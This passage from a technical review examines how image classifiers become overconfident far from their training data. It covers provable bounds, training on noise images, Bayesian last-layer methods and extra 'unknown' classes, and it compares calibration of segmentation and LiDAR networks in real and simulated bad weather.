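A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored points, here the $N$ training examples $x_l$. The logit of class $k$ is

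$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2},$$

where the $\alpha_{kl}$ are learned weights and $\gamma$ sets how quickly a stored point loses its influence. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, and the softmax of equal logits is uniform.

Hein and colleagues note that people already knew this qualitatively, and they supply an exact distance. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $A = \max_{j,k} \sum_l |\alpha_{jl} - \alpha_{kl}|$ measure how much the weights of two classes can differ. If

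$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

then every class has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

This holds because no exponential in the sum is larger than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so any two logits differ by at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. By the condition, this is at most $\log(1 + K\epsilon)$. The probability $p_k = 1/\sum_j e^{f_j - f_k}$ therefore lies between $\frac{1}{K(1+K\epsilon)}$ and $\frac{1+K\epsilon}{K}$, both of which are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

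With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, confidence is at most 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64 and at most 0.101 beyond 3.04. A tighter guarantee requires only a little more distance because the exponentials shrink quickly.

The bound applies only to this kind of network, and Hein and colleagues call a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. The bound also depends on the distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how hard an image is to recognize. A blurred photograph can be closer to the original than another sharp photograph of the same object.

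### Training on noise images

Hein and colleagues also tried to teach ordinary networks to be uncertain. Their first method, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a term to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training images. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on a noise image $z$, so training lowers that confidence. They set $\lambda = 1$ and filled half of each training batch with noise.

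The second method, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, then trains on that version. The search runs before each update and takes 40 gradient steps, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Training therefore takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training.

These are the mean confidences of the CIFAR-10 network:

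| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet, other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both methods made the network uniform on noise, but only ACET withstood a search for confident noise images, even though the test used 200 steps instead of 40. Neither method had much effect on three of the four sets of unrelated images, but the network trained on house numbers changed more. ACET lowered its confidence from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms and from 0.732 to 0.435 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network's confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 0.821 to 0.752.

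With ACET, test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rose only from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. The signed calibration gap on clean images, calculated from the reported figures, shrank slightly, from +0.038 to +0.032 on CIFAR-10 and from +0.071 to +0.050 on CIFAR-100.

ACET does not guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the trained network is still a ReLU network. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images as in the previous section, every ACET network eventually reached 99.9% confidence. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed to reach that confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. The factor rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. For the house-number network, half of the scaled images still had a confidence above 95% after their pixels were returned to the valid range.

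These experiments test unrelated images rather than corrupted ones. The CIFAR-10 network was as confident as before on photographs of unrelated objects, so it probably did not become much less confident on blurred photographs of the kinds of objects it was trained to recognize.

### Joining density models to the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained a guarantee for ReLU networks by adding two models that estimate how typical an input is. One, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, estimates the density of the training images at $x$. The other, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, does the same for a broad collection of unrelated images. The final probability of class $y$ is

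$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's softmax and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unrelated to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. This is a weighted average of the network's answer and a uniform one. Suppose a ten-class network is 100% confident. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is 100 times $p_{\text{out}}$, the final confidence is 0.99. If the two are equal it is 0.55, and if $p_{\text{in}}$ is a hundredth of $p_{\text{out}}$ it is 0.11.

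For the guarantee, $p_{\text{in}}$ must become negligible compared with $p_{\text{out}}$ far from the data. More powerful density models give no direct control over what happens there, so Meinke and Hein used mixtures of 100 Gaussians for each density. They forced every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be at least twice as wide as any in $p_{\text{in}}$. A narrow Gaussian falls off faster than a wide one, so the ratio goes to zero, and the confidence follows because

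$$p(y \mid x) \leq \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right).$$

This gives an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$, whatever the network's own softmax outputs are. The distance depends on the centers and widths of the Gaussians.

They also certify whole neighborhoods. To bound the confidence everywhere within a distance $R$ of a point $x_0$, they pretend that every center in $p_{\text{in}}$ is closer to $x_0$ by $R$ and every center in $p_{\text{out}}$ farther away by $R$. If $b$ is the resulting ratio of densities, then no point in the ball has a confidence above

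$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + Kb/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}.$$

The ball can contain infinitely many images, but the calculation takes only one evaluation of each mixture and no search.

The comparison with other methods used 200 images of uniform noise and, around each, the largest ball in which the certified classifier provably stays below 1.1 times uniform confidence. A search then looked in those balls for images on which other classifiers were confident, counting a success if the confidence exceeded the median on the classifier's own test images. On all five data sets, the search succeeded every time against the plain network and a deep ensemble of five. Against Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the variance of its predictions, it succeeded between 72.5% and 100% of the time, and against ACET up to 3.5% of the time. It never succeeded against the certified classifier, as the proof guarantees.

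The method needs a large set of unrelated images, here the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Mixing a uniform prediction into a network's output never changes the top-ranked class, but training everything together did change the networks somewhat, and test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

The certified network was also no better at recognizing unfamiliar photographs than a network trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be uncertain on the same unrelated images but provides no guarantee. A randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image 94.2% of the time for the certified network, 95.3% for outlier exposure, and 87.3% for the plain network.

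Under corruption, the weight on the uniform answer depends on how typical an image looks, not on how often the network gets such images right. The network would therefore lose confidence on an unusual-looking image that it classifies easily, but not on a typical-looking one that it gets wrong. Calibration on foggy images would require accuracy to fall in step with typicality, which the theorem does not guarantee.

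### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the trained network and replace only the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution. Their theorem covers two-class problems. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer, $\mu$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the Gaussian around them. The logit then has a mean of $\langle \mu, \phi \rangle$ and a variance of $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. Averaging the probability over this uncertainty gives approximately $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ with

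$$z(x) = \frac{\langle \mu, \phi(x) \rangle}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}.$$

The denominator acts like a temperature that varies with the input. Because it is always positive, $z$ has the same sign as the original logit, so the predicted class never changes.

Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in a straight line, $\phi(\alpha x) = \alpha U x + c$. The numerator is then proportional to $\alpha$, but so is the square root in the denominator. The two growth rates cancel, and

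$$|z(\alpha x)| \;\to\; \frac{|\langle \mu, Ux \rangle|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top \Sigma\,(Ux)}} \;\leq\; \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that $\Sigma$ has in any direction. Confidence therefore levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights, but the last layer is enough.

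The cap can still be very close to 1. In the one-dimensional classifier of the previous section, the first logit exceeds the second by $x$. Suppose an uncertain weight with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$ multiplies that difference. The confidence at three distances is then:

| $s$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.9998 | 0.9999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
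| 1 | 0.700 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.690 |

The cap has no practical value when $s$ is small. A large $s$ brings the cap closer to 0.5 but also lowers the confidence at $x = 1$, where there was training data.

The covariance comes from a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian at the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the loss there:

$$\Sigma = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I + H\right)^{-1}.$$

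Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior. Since $H$ sums contributions from all training examples, directions that the data constrain well have very little variance, and the confidence cap along them can be close to 1. Raising $\sigma_0^2$ lowers confidence everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues chose its value by balancing the fit to held-out images against uncertainty on uniform noise.

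In the two-class tests, networks were trained on the two most easily confused classes of each data set and tested on uniform noise images scaled by 100. The plain networks had a mean confidence between 98.8% and 100% on this noise. The last-layer method reduced it to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% is a uniform prediction. But it also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4% on the CIFAR-10 pair and from 99.9% to 79.4% on the MNIST pair. Networks of this kind classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, so the method presumably made the MNIST network heavily underconfident.

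The theorem does not cover more than two classes, where the cap can vary widely. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method's mean confidence was 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network but 99.9% for the MNIST network. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network's variances were too small. Using a Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6% but raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 61.8%, so neither version was consistently better.

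The method's main attraction is that it takes little computation. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that it works on a network someone else has trained, because the only additional step is to compute the curvature and invert it. For CIFAR-10 this took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer versions took 100 to 151 seconds for the same predictions. With many classes, even the last layer's covariance becomes too large to invert directly, so Kristiadi and colleagues approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices, one for the classes and one for the features.

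### Variance that grows faster than the logits

The cap is not uniform because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three authors, makes the standard deviation grow faster. They add to each logit a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLU units whose switching points lie at regular intervals outward from the origin. At a distance $x$ in one dimension, every unit with a switching point $c$ below $x$ is on and contributes $(x - c)^2$ to the variance. The total is proportional to

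$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2 \, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

A network with finitely many units runs out of units to switch on, so its variance grows only quadratically. With the extra term, the logit's mean still grows like $\alpha$ along a ray, but its standard deviation grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the confidence tends to exactly $1/K$ along every ray, for any number of classes $K$. The proof uses an approximation to the average over logits. The confidence falls because, far from the data, each random draw still gives a near-certain prediction, but the draws favor all the classes equally often.

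Convergence can be slow. With an added variance of $0.1 \cdot x^3/3$, the classifier with $s = 0.5$ from the table has a confidence of 0.89 at $x = 10$, 0.70 at $x = 100$ and still 0.52 at $x = 10{,}000$. Its confidence hardly changes at $x = 1$, because $x^3$ is small there. This is why the term can be added after training, once the data have been centered and scaled to lie near the origin. The term leaves the average logits unchanged and requires one extra pass through the network per prediction.

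They applied it to three other Bayesian methods and tested the results on uniform noise scaled by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from between 46% and 65% to between 22% and 30%, still above the 10% that the theorem gives in the limit.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid and colleagues do without a distribution over weights and add a class that stands for "none of the above." The ordinary logits are linear in the network's last features $G(x)$. The extra one is linear in their squares:

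$$z_{K+1}(x) = \langle w, G(x)^2 \rangle + b, \qquad \text{every entry of } w \text{ positive.}$$

When the features grow along a ray, the ordinary logits grow linearly and the extra logit grows quadratically, so it eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network, the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 1 along a ray. They also prove that, for a ReLU network that meets a condition similar to that of the original theorem, the extra class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray.

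Neither result gives the distance at which this happens, which depends on the learned weights. If the one-dimensional classifier has an extra class with logit $0.1x^2 - 4$, that class has a probability of 0.005 at $x = 1$. At $x = 10$ the classifier is still 98% confident in an ordinary class. The extra class becomes the most likely only at about $x = 13$, and by $x = 20$ it has nearly all the probability.

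The extra class requires a set of out-of-distribution images to train on and one more row of weights. Engineers can train the network this way from the start or fine-tune an existing one.

Corrupted images are a problem for networks with an extra class, because their true label is always one of the original classes. Any probability assigned to the extra class on a foggy photograph lowers the confidence in the correct answer as well as in wrong ones. This improves calibration if the network was overconfident by about that much, but otherwise the network is still miscalibrated.

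### What happens on corrupted images

The infinite-feature paper measured the same classifiers on distant inputs and on CIFAR-10-C. It lists mean confidence and accuracy for a ResNet-18, both on clean images and averaged over all corruption types and severities, from which one can calculate the signed gap:

| Method | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, corrupted | Change | Brier score, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
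| Plain network | +0.027 | +0.148 | 0.121 | 0.402 |
| Temperature scaling | +0.007 | +0.103 | 0.096 | 0.378 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | +0.088 | 0.085 | 0.354 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.009 | +0.061 | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| With cubic variance, tuned on held-out images | −0.013 | +0.058 | 0.071 | 0.363 |
| With cubic variance, tuned on noise as well | −0.084 | −0.021 | 0.063 | 0.363 |

The last-layer Laplace approximation helped. Its calibration gap widened less than the ensemble's, and it needed a small fraction of the computation, though the ensemble was more accurate and had the best Brier score. This is a better result than last-layer variational inference and last-layer dropout achieved on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 benchmark.

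Going from a cap to fully uniform confidence only reduced the gap on corrupted images from +0.061 to +0.058 and left the Brier score the same. This is expected from the design, since the added variance is small near the training data and corrupted images are not far away. These figures include the effect of also applying the cubic term to the network's hidden layers, where a shifted image might look more distant.

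Tuning on noise produced the smallest average gap on corrupted images, −0.021, because that classifier was already underconfident by 0.084 on clean images. Like the newer ImageNet models, it had a margin before it became overconfident. The average probably combines underconfidence on mild corruptions with overconfidence on severe ones, and the unchanged Brier score suggests that the classifier's probabilities were no better overall.

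The ECE values in the same paper are harder to use. It reports 13.9% for the plain network on clean images, with a mean confidence of 97.0% and an accuracy of 94.3%. With that confidence and accuracy, the ECE can't exceed 8.7%. No bin can have an accuracy above 100%, so underconfident bins contribute at most 3.0 points, and overconfident bins contribute 2.7 points more than underconfident ones. The reported value may be an average over bins that isn't weighted by their size. The paper argues from its ECE values that training a network to detect out-of-distribution images, including with ACET, generally harms its calibration on clean data. The signed gaps calculated above from Hein and colleagues' results for ACET point slightly the other way.

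Both Bayesian papers also include tests on rotated MNIST digits, where the Laplace methods had lower Brier scores than the plain network and temperature scaling, and the cubic variance lowered the scores further. On CIFAR-10-C, the cubic variance gave almost no further improvement.

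## Driving scenes in other countries, at night and in bad weather

Many of the shifted images discussed so far are photographs of single objects that software has blurred or fogged. Driving scenes contain dozens of objects, and some were recorded in other countries or in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Comparing calibration in real and simulated bad weather shows how well simulation predicts how much calibration worsens.

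### Calibration over pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. The network produces a set of logits for each pixel, so each pixel has its own predicted class and confidence. To compute ECE, researchers usually pool the pixels of all test images and bin them by confidence.

The usual measure of segmentation quality is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of correctly labeled pixels by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to that class, then averages over the classes. Bicycles therefore count as much as road in mIoU, whereas ECE weights every pixel equally, so road, buildings and sky dominate it. If bicycles cover 0.5% of the pixels and a network goes from labeling them all correctly to getting them all wrong at 90% confidence, mIoU over 19 classes falls by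 about 5 points, while ECE rises by at most 0.45 points.

One image from Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, has about two million pixels, which makes any test set look enormous. But neighboring pixels are not independent. If a network mistakes a wet road for a sidewalk, thousands of pixels are wrong together. Suppose that whether one pixel is right has a correlation of 0.01 with whether any other pixel in the same image is right. Then $m$ pixels from one image carry about as much information as

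$$\frac{m}{1 + 0.01\,(m-1)}$$

independent ones. That is 99.5 for 20,000 pixels and 100 for two million, so only more images can make the estimate more certain.

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, show how much the choice of what to resample can affect a comparison of calibration. Their terrain classifier for search-and-rescue robots labels small image patches, and its ECE was 1.8 points higher on one test set than on another. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was +0.5 to +3.2 points when they resampled single patches, but −2.2 to +5.9 when they resampled whole images, so the difference could be chance.

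### Networks trained on Cityscapes, tested in India and in bad weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of real shifts. The researchers tested networks trained on Cityscapes, which shows 50 European cities, mostly German, by day and in generally good weather. One shifted test set, IDD, comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. The other, ACDC, shows streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night. De Jorge and colleagues scored the networks only on the 19 Cityscapes classes, so the true label is always a class the networks were trained on.

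The older networks use ResNets with 18, 50 or 101 layers. Among the newer ones, SETR and Segmenter are built on a large ViT, SegFormer is a transformer designed for segmentation, and ConvNeXt is the convolutional network from the ImageNet comparisons. Each network uses its original training recipe, so a difference between two of them may come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

The main results appear as plots, but the appendix of *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* gives exact figures for several networks. All values are percentages:

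| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, IDD | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.20 | 19.63 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.27 | 20.07 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |

All four networks were well calibrated on Cityscapes and badly calibrated on ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues describe the increase in ECE as roughly fortyfold, but they divide by the lowest Cityscapes ECE of any network. Each network in the table had an ECE on ACDC 11 to 30 times its own ECE on Cityscapes. The absolute increase is more informative, at 18 to 19 points for all four.

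The newer networks were more accurate under shift but no better calibrated. On ACDC, ConvNeXt-B had an mIoU 14 points above the ResNet's and a slightly higher ECE. No family in the collection had the best calibration everywhere, and mIoU showed no clear relation to ECE on any of the three sets. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the newer designs kept their calibration better on ImageNet. The last stage of training, which was on Cityscapes for every network here, may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on skin images also removed much of the newer ImageNet models' advantage.

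Segmenter's mIoU was slightly higher on ACDC than on IDD, yet its ECE was more than four times as high. Night scenes may have caused errors over large areas, such as sky and road, which would affect ECE more than mIoU. The published ACDC figures pool night, fog, rain and snow, so they can't show which condition increased ECE most.

The same appendix also compares training setups. Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on the larger version of ImageNet raised its mIoU on ACDC from 58.8% to 60.6%, but also raised its ECE from 19.0% to 20.1%. Training SegFormer-B5 for half as long nearly halved its ECE on Cityscapes, from 1.93% to 1.07%, but left it at about 21% on ACDC.

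Mask2Former predicts a set of object masks with a class for each, and combines them to get each pixel's probabilities. It had the best mIoU on all three sets. It was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, but its ECE rose less than the other networks' as the shift grew.

On ACDC, the newer networks' confidence separated right pixels from wrong ones better than the ResNets' did, an improvement that ECE doesn't measure. The ResNets were better at this on Cityscapes. A system that ignores its least confident pixels would therefore gain from a newer network in bad weather, even though the network's confidence still wouldn't match its accuracy.

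### What recalibration recovers

De Jorge and colleagues set aside some of the Cityscapes validation cities to fit three recalibration methods. Plain temperature scaling improved the calibration of all the networks on Cityscapes, but on IDD and ACDC the gains were small relative to the remaining error.

The second method groups the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features and fits a temperature for each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This helped little when all the calibration images came from Cityscapes, because no cluster resembled a snowy street at night. Randomly changing the colors and brightness of the calibration images didn't reliably help either. Clustering images from all three data sets lowered the ECE substantially, but that requires labeled images from the places where the system will be used.

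Clustering also has a mathematical weakness. Suppose a network is underconfident by 10 points on half of the pixels in a confidence bin and overconfident by 10 points on the other half. Its ECE over all of them is zero. A recalibration that leaves both halves overconfident by 5 points has improved each half, and yet the overall ECE has risen to 5%. Lowering the ECE of every cluster therefore doesn't guarantee a lower ECE overall. (The recalibrated network is arguably still the better one, since the original zero came from errors canceling.)

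Local temperature scaling was clearly the best method under shift. It uses a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. Fitted only on Cityscapes, it lowered the ECE on ACDC so much that for some networks it beat a single temperature fitted on ACDC images. On Cityscapes, plain temperature scaling was better. When the extra network was given only one of its two inputs, the image was usually more useful on ACDC and the logits on Cityscapes.

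Newer results are less favorable to the local method. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, fitted recalibration methods on clean Cityscapes images and tested them on images with simulated noise, blur, brightening, JPEG compression or fog:

| ECE, % | Clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 6.3 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
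| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 4.4 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| The same ensemble with temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Averaging and temperature scaling each removed part of the error, and together they removed more than half of it under strong corruption. Temperature scaling helped much less on strongly corrupted images than on clean ones, which is consistent with the 2019 benchmark results.

Under strong corruption, an ensemble that averages logits instead of probabilities had an ECE of 7.1% after plain temperature scaling and 7.2% after the local version. Kirscher and colleagues traced part of the local method's poor result to its input. Adding 5 to every logit of a pixel leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the extra network reads the raw logits and may choose a different temperature. When they gave the network the logarithms of the probabilities instead, the ECE fell to 6.3%. That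 improvement over plain temperature scaling is small compared with the one de Jorge and colleagues found on ACDC, but the corruptions were simpler than real weather, so an extra network that reads the image may have had less useful information.

### Real and simulated weather compared

The Kirscher figures come from simulated corruption, and the ACDC figures from real weather. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) fine-tuned SAM2, a segmentation model pretrained on a very large image collection, on Cityscapes and tested it on Cityscapes images with simulated rain or fog. Its mIoU fell from 76.6% to 46.7% in rain and 54.0% in fog, but its ECE rose only from 0.95% to 5.09% in rain and 3.09% in fog.

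The ACDC results differ greatly from those for simulated weather. In simulated rain, SAM2's mIoU fell by 30 points and its ECE rose by about 4. In ACDC's real bad weather, Segmenter's mIoU fell by 13 points and its ECE rose by about 18. Some of the difference must come from the networks. Simulated weather also keeps the streets, camera and daylight of the original Cityscapes images, while ACDC has other streets and includes night. Calibration gets worse in both real and simulated weather, but the simulated figures are a poor guide to how much it worsens in real weather.

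Landgraf and colleagues also tested four uncertainty methods. Test-time augmentation averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of an image. Their sub-ensemble has one encoder shared by ten decoders, which turn the encoder's features into labels. Evidential learning trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass.

| ECE, % | Clean | Simulated rain | Simulated fog |
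|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 |
| Evidential learning | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 |

Under shift, test-time augmentation was the only method to beat the single network, and only in rain. In fog it more than doubled the calibration error, possibly by lowering confidence too far, but the study doesn't report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. The sub-ensemble had the lowest ECE on clean images but lost that advantage in rain and fog. Its members share an encoder, so they receive the same distorted features and their predictions can differ less than those of the separately trained networks in a deep ensemble. It was still the best at flagging its errors in fog, where 89% of its wrong pixels had above-median uncertainty, compared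 with 80% for the single network.

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a challenge that tested the same networks on real and simulated conditions. In one track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. The organizers measured ECE on ACDC and on four sets of altered Cityscapes images, with raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects or swapped backgrounds, and published the average.

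*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winning entry. They added a single linear layer to DINOv2, a ViT pretrained without labels on a large image collection, and fine-tuned the whole network. Their models of this kind had an average ECE of 1.7% to 2.5%, compared with 30.7% for the organizers' SegFormer-B5 baseline. If the average is a plain mean over the five sets, the model with the 1.7% average had an ECE of at most 8.5% on ACDC, less than half of what de Jorge and colleagues measured for any network in the table above.

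Large-scale pretraining may not explain the low values, because Kerssies and colleagues also fine-tuned a small published ViT pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet, and it too reached 1.7%, with an mIoU of just 44.9%. They write that they don't know why the values are so low. Comparisons with other entries are also unreliable. The PixOOD entry, for example, used a rescaled score for how unusual a pixel looks instead of the probability of its class, and an ECE computed from such a score doesn't measure calibration. The SegFormer-B5 figure is also hard to explain, because it is well above the 21.4% that de Jorge and colleagues found for SegFormer-B5 on ACDC alone, even though four of the five sets in the average are altered Cityscapes images.

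For individual test sets, Kerssies and colleagues report only a score that combines segmentation quality with several measures of confidence, including ECE. Of the 18 entries they list, 14 scored lower on real ACDC scenes than on simulated raindrops. Their best models scored 67 to 69 on ACDC and about 74 on raindrops. This supports the view that simulated weather is too easy, though it is unclear from the combined score how much of the gap is due to calibration.

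Smith and Ferrie (2026) did not reproduce DINOv2's advantage in *U-SEG*, a later study that compared it with a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. No network was consistently the most reliable under shift, but they had difficulty training DINOv2, which limits the comparison. They also used a Mask2Former decoder with every network, and Kerssies and colleagues had found that this decoder raised the average ECE of their largest DINOv2 model from 1.8% to 5.0%. The low BRAVO figures may therefore depend on the simple linear layer as much as on DINOv2.

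### LiDAR in fog and snow

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Each scan is a cloud of points, and a network assigns a class to every point. In *Calib3D*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of 28 such networks. They computed the ECE of each scan and then averaged over scans. Errors in different scans can't cancel this way, so for scans of equal size the result is at least as high as the ECE over all points pooled. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for cameras.

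On clean scans from two driving data sets, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, most networks had an ECE between 2% and 6%. The shift tests used one network, MinkUNet, and simulated weather and sensor faults:

| ECE, % | nuScenes | nuScenes, temperature scaling | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.45 | 2.34 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| Fog | 5.52 | 5.42 | 12.66 | 12.55 |
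| Wet ground | 2.63 | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.46 |
| Snow | 13.79 | 13.32 | 7.10 | 6.96 |
| Motion blur | 9.54 | 9.29 | 11.31 | 11.16 |
| Missing beams | 2.58 | 2.48 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Crosstalk between sensors | 13.64 | 13.00 | 4.93 | 4.83 |
| Different sensor | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.15 | 3.13 |

Losing some of the laser beams had little effect, but fog, snow and motion blur caused damage that varied by data set. Snow was the worst condition on nuScenes and fog was the worst on SemanticKITTI, so a ranking of weather conditions from one LiDAR data set may not hold for another. Temperature scaling recovered almost nothing, partly because the network was already close to calibrated on clean scans, which left little for a fitted temperature to correct.

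Kong and colleagues noticed that accuracy falls for distant points but confidence does not fall as much. Their method, depth-aware scaling, raises the temperature with distance. The temperature of a point at distance $d$ is $(k_1 d + k_2)\,T$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are learned and $T$ is higher for points with uncertain predictions. For illustration, if $k_1$ were 0.02 per meter and $k_2$ were 1, a point 50 meters away would have nearly twice the temperature of one at 5 meters with the same $T$. Averaged over the simulated conditions, the method lowered the ECE from 6.8% to 5.6% on nuScenes and from 6.1% to 5.0% on SemanticKITTI. In snow on nuScenes, the ECE was still 11.3% with the method.

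The study also includes real bad weather, from the SemanticSTF data set. Three networks had an ECE of 5.3% to 5.9% on it, but they had also trained on it. These figures therefore measure calibration in familiar bad weather and can't confirm or contradict the simulated results for fog and snow.

### From simulation to real scenes

Simulated scenes are attractive training data because they are easy to label. Networks that Kong and colleagues trained and tested on simulated LiDAR scans had an ECE of only 1.7% to 2.4%, probably because simulated scans are simpler than real ones. They warn against expecting the same on real roads. Smith and Ferrie trained networks on VIPER, a data set of simulated street images, and tested them on the real images of Cityscapes, then did the reverse. Segmentation quality and calibration both got much worse. Averaging several predictions, from dropout or from altered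 copies of the image, often improved calibration, but the benefit varied so much with the data and the network that they advise testing each combination before relying on it.

Argüello Ron and colleagues compared rendered images of a disaster-training arena with photographs of the physical arena. Their terrain classifier was badly overconfident on both, with an ECE of 38.5% on the rendered images and 40.3% on the photographs. A YOLOv8 network that outlines regions of an image seemed much better calibrated on the photographs, where its ECE was 3.5%, compared with 44.8% on the rendered images. But this network labels a pixel only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the share of pixels it labeled fell from 6.0% to 1.0%, so the ECE on the photographs covers only a few easy regions. When a segmentation network may leave pixels unlabeled, its ECE should be reported with the share of the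 scene it labeled.

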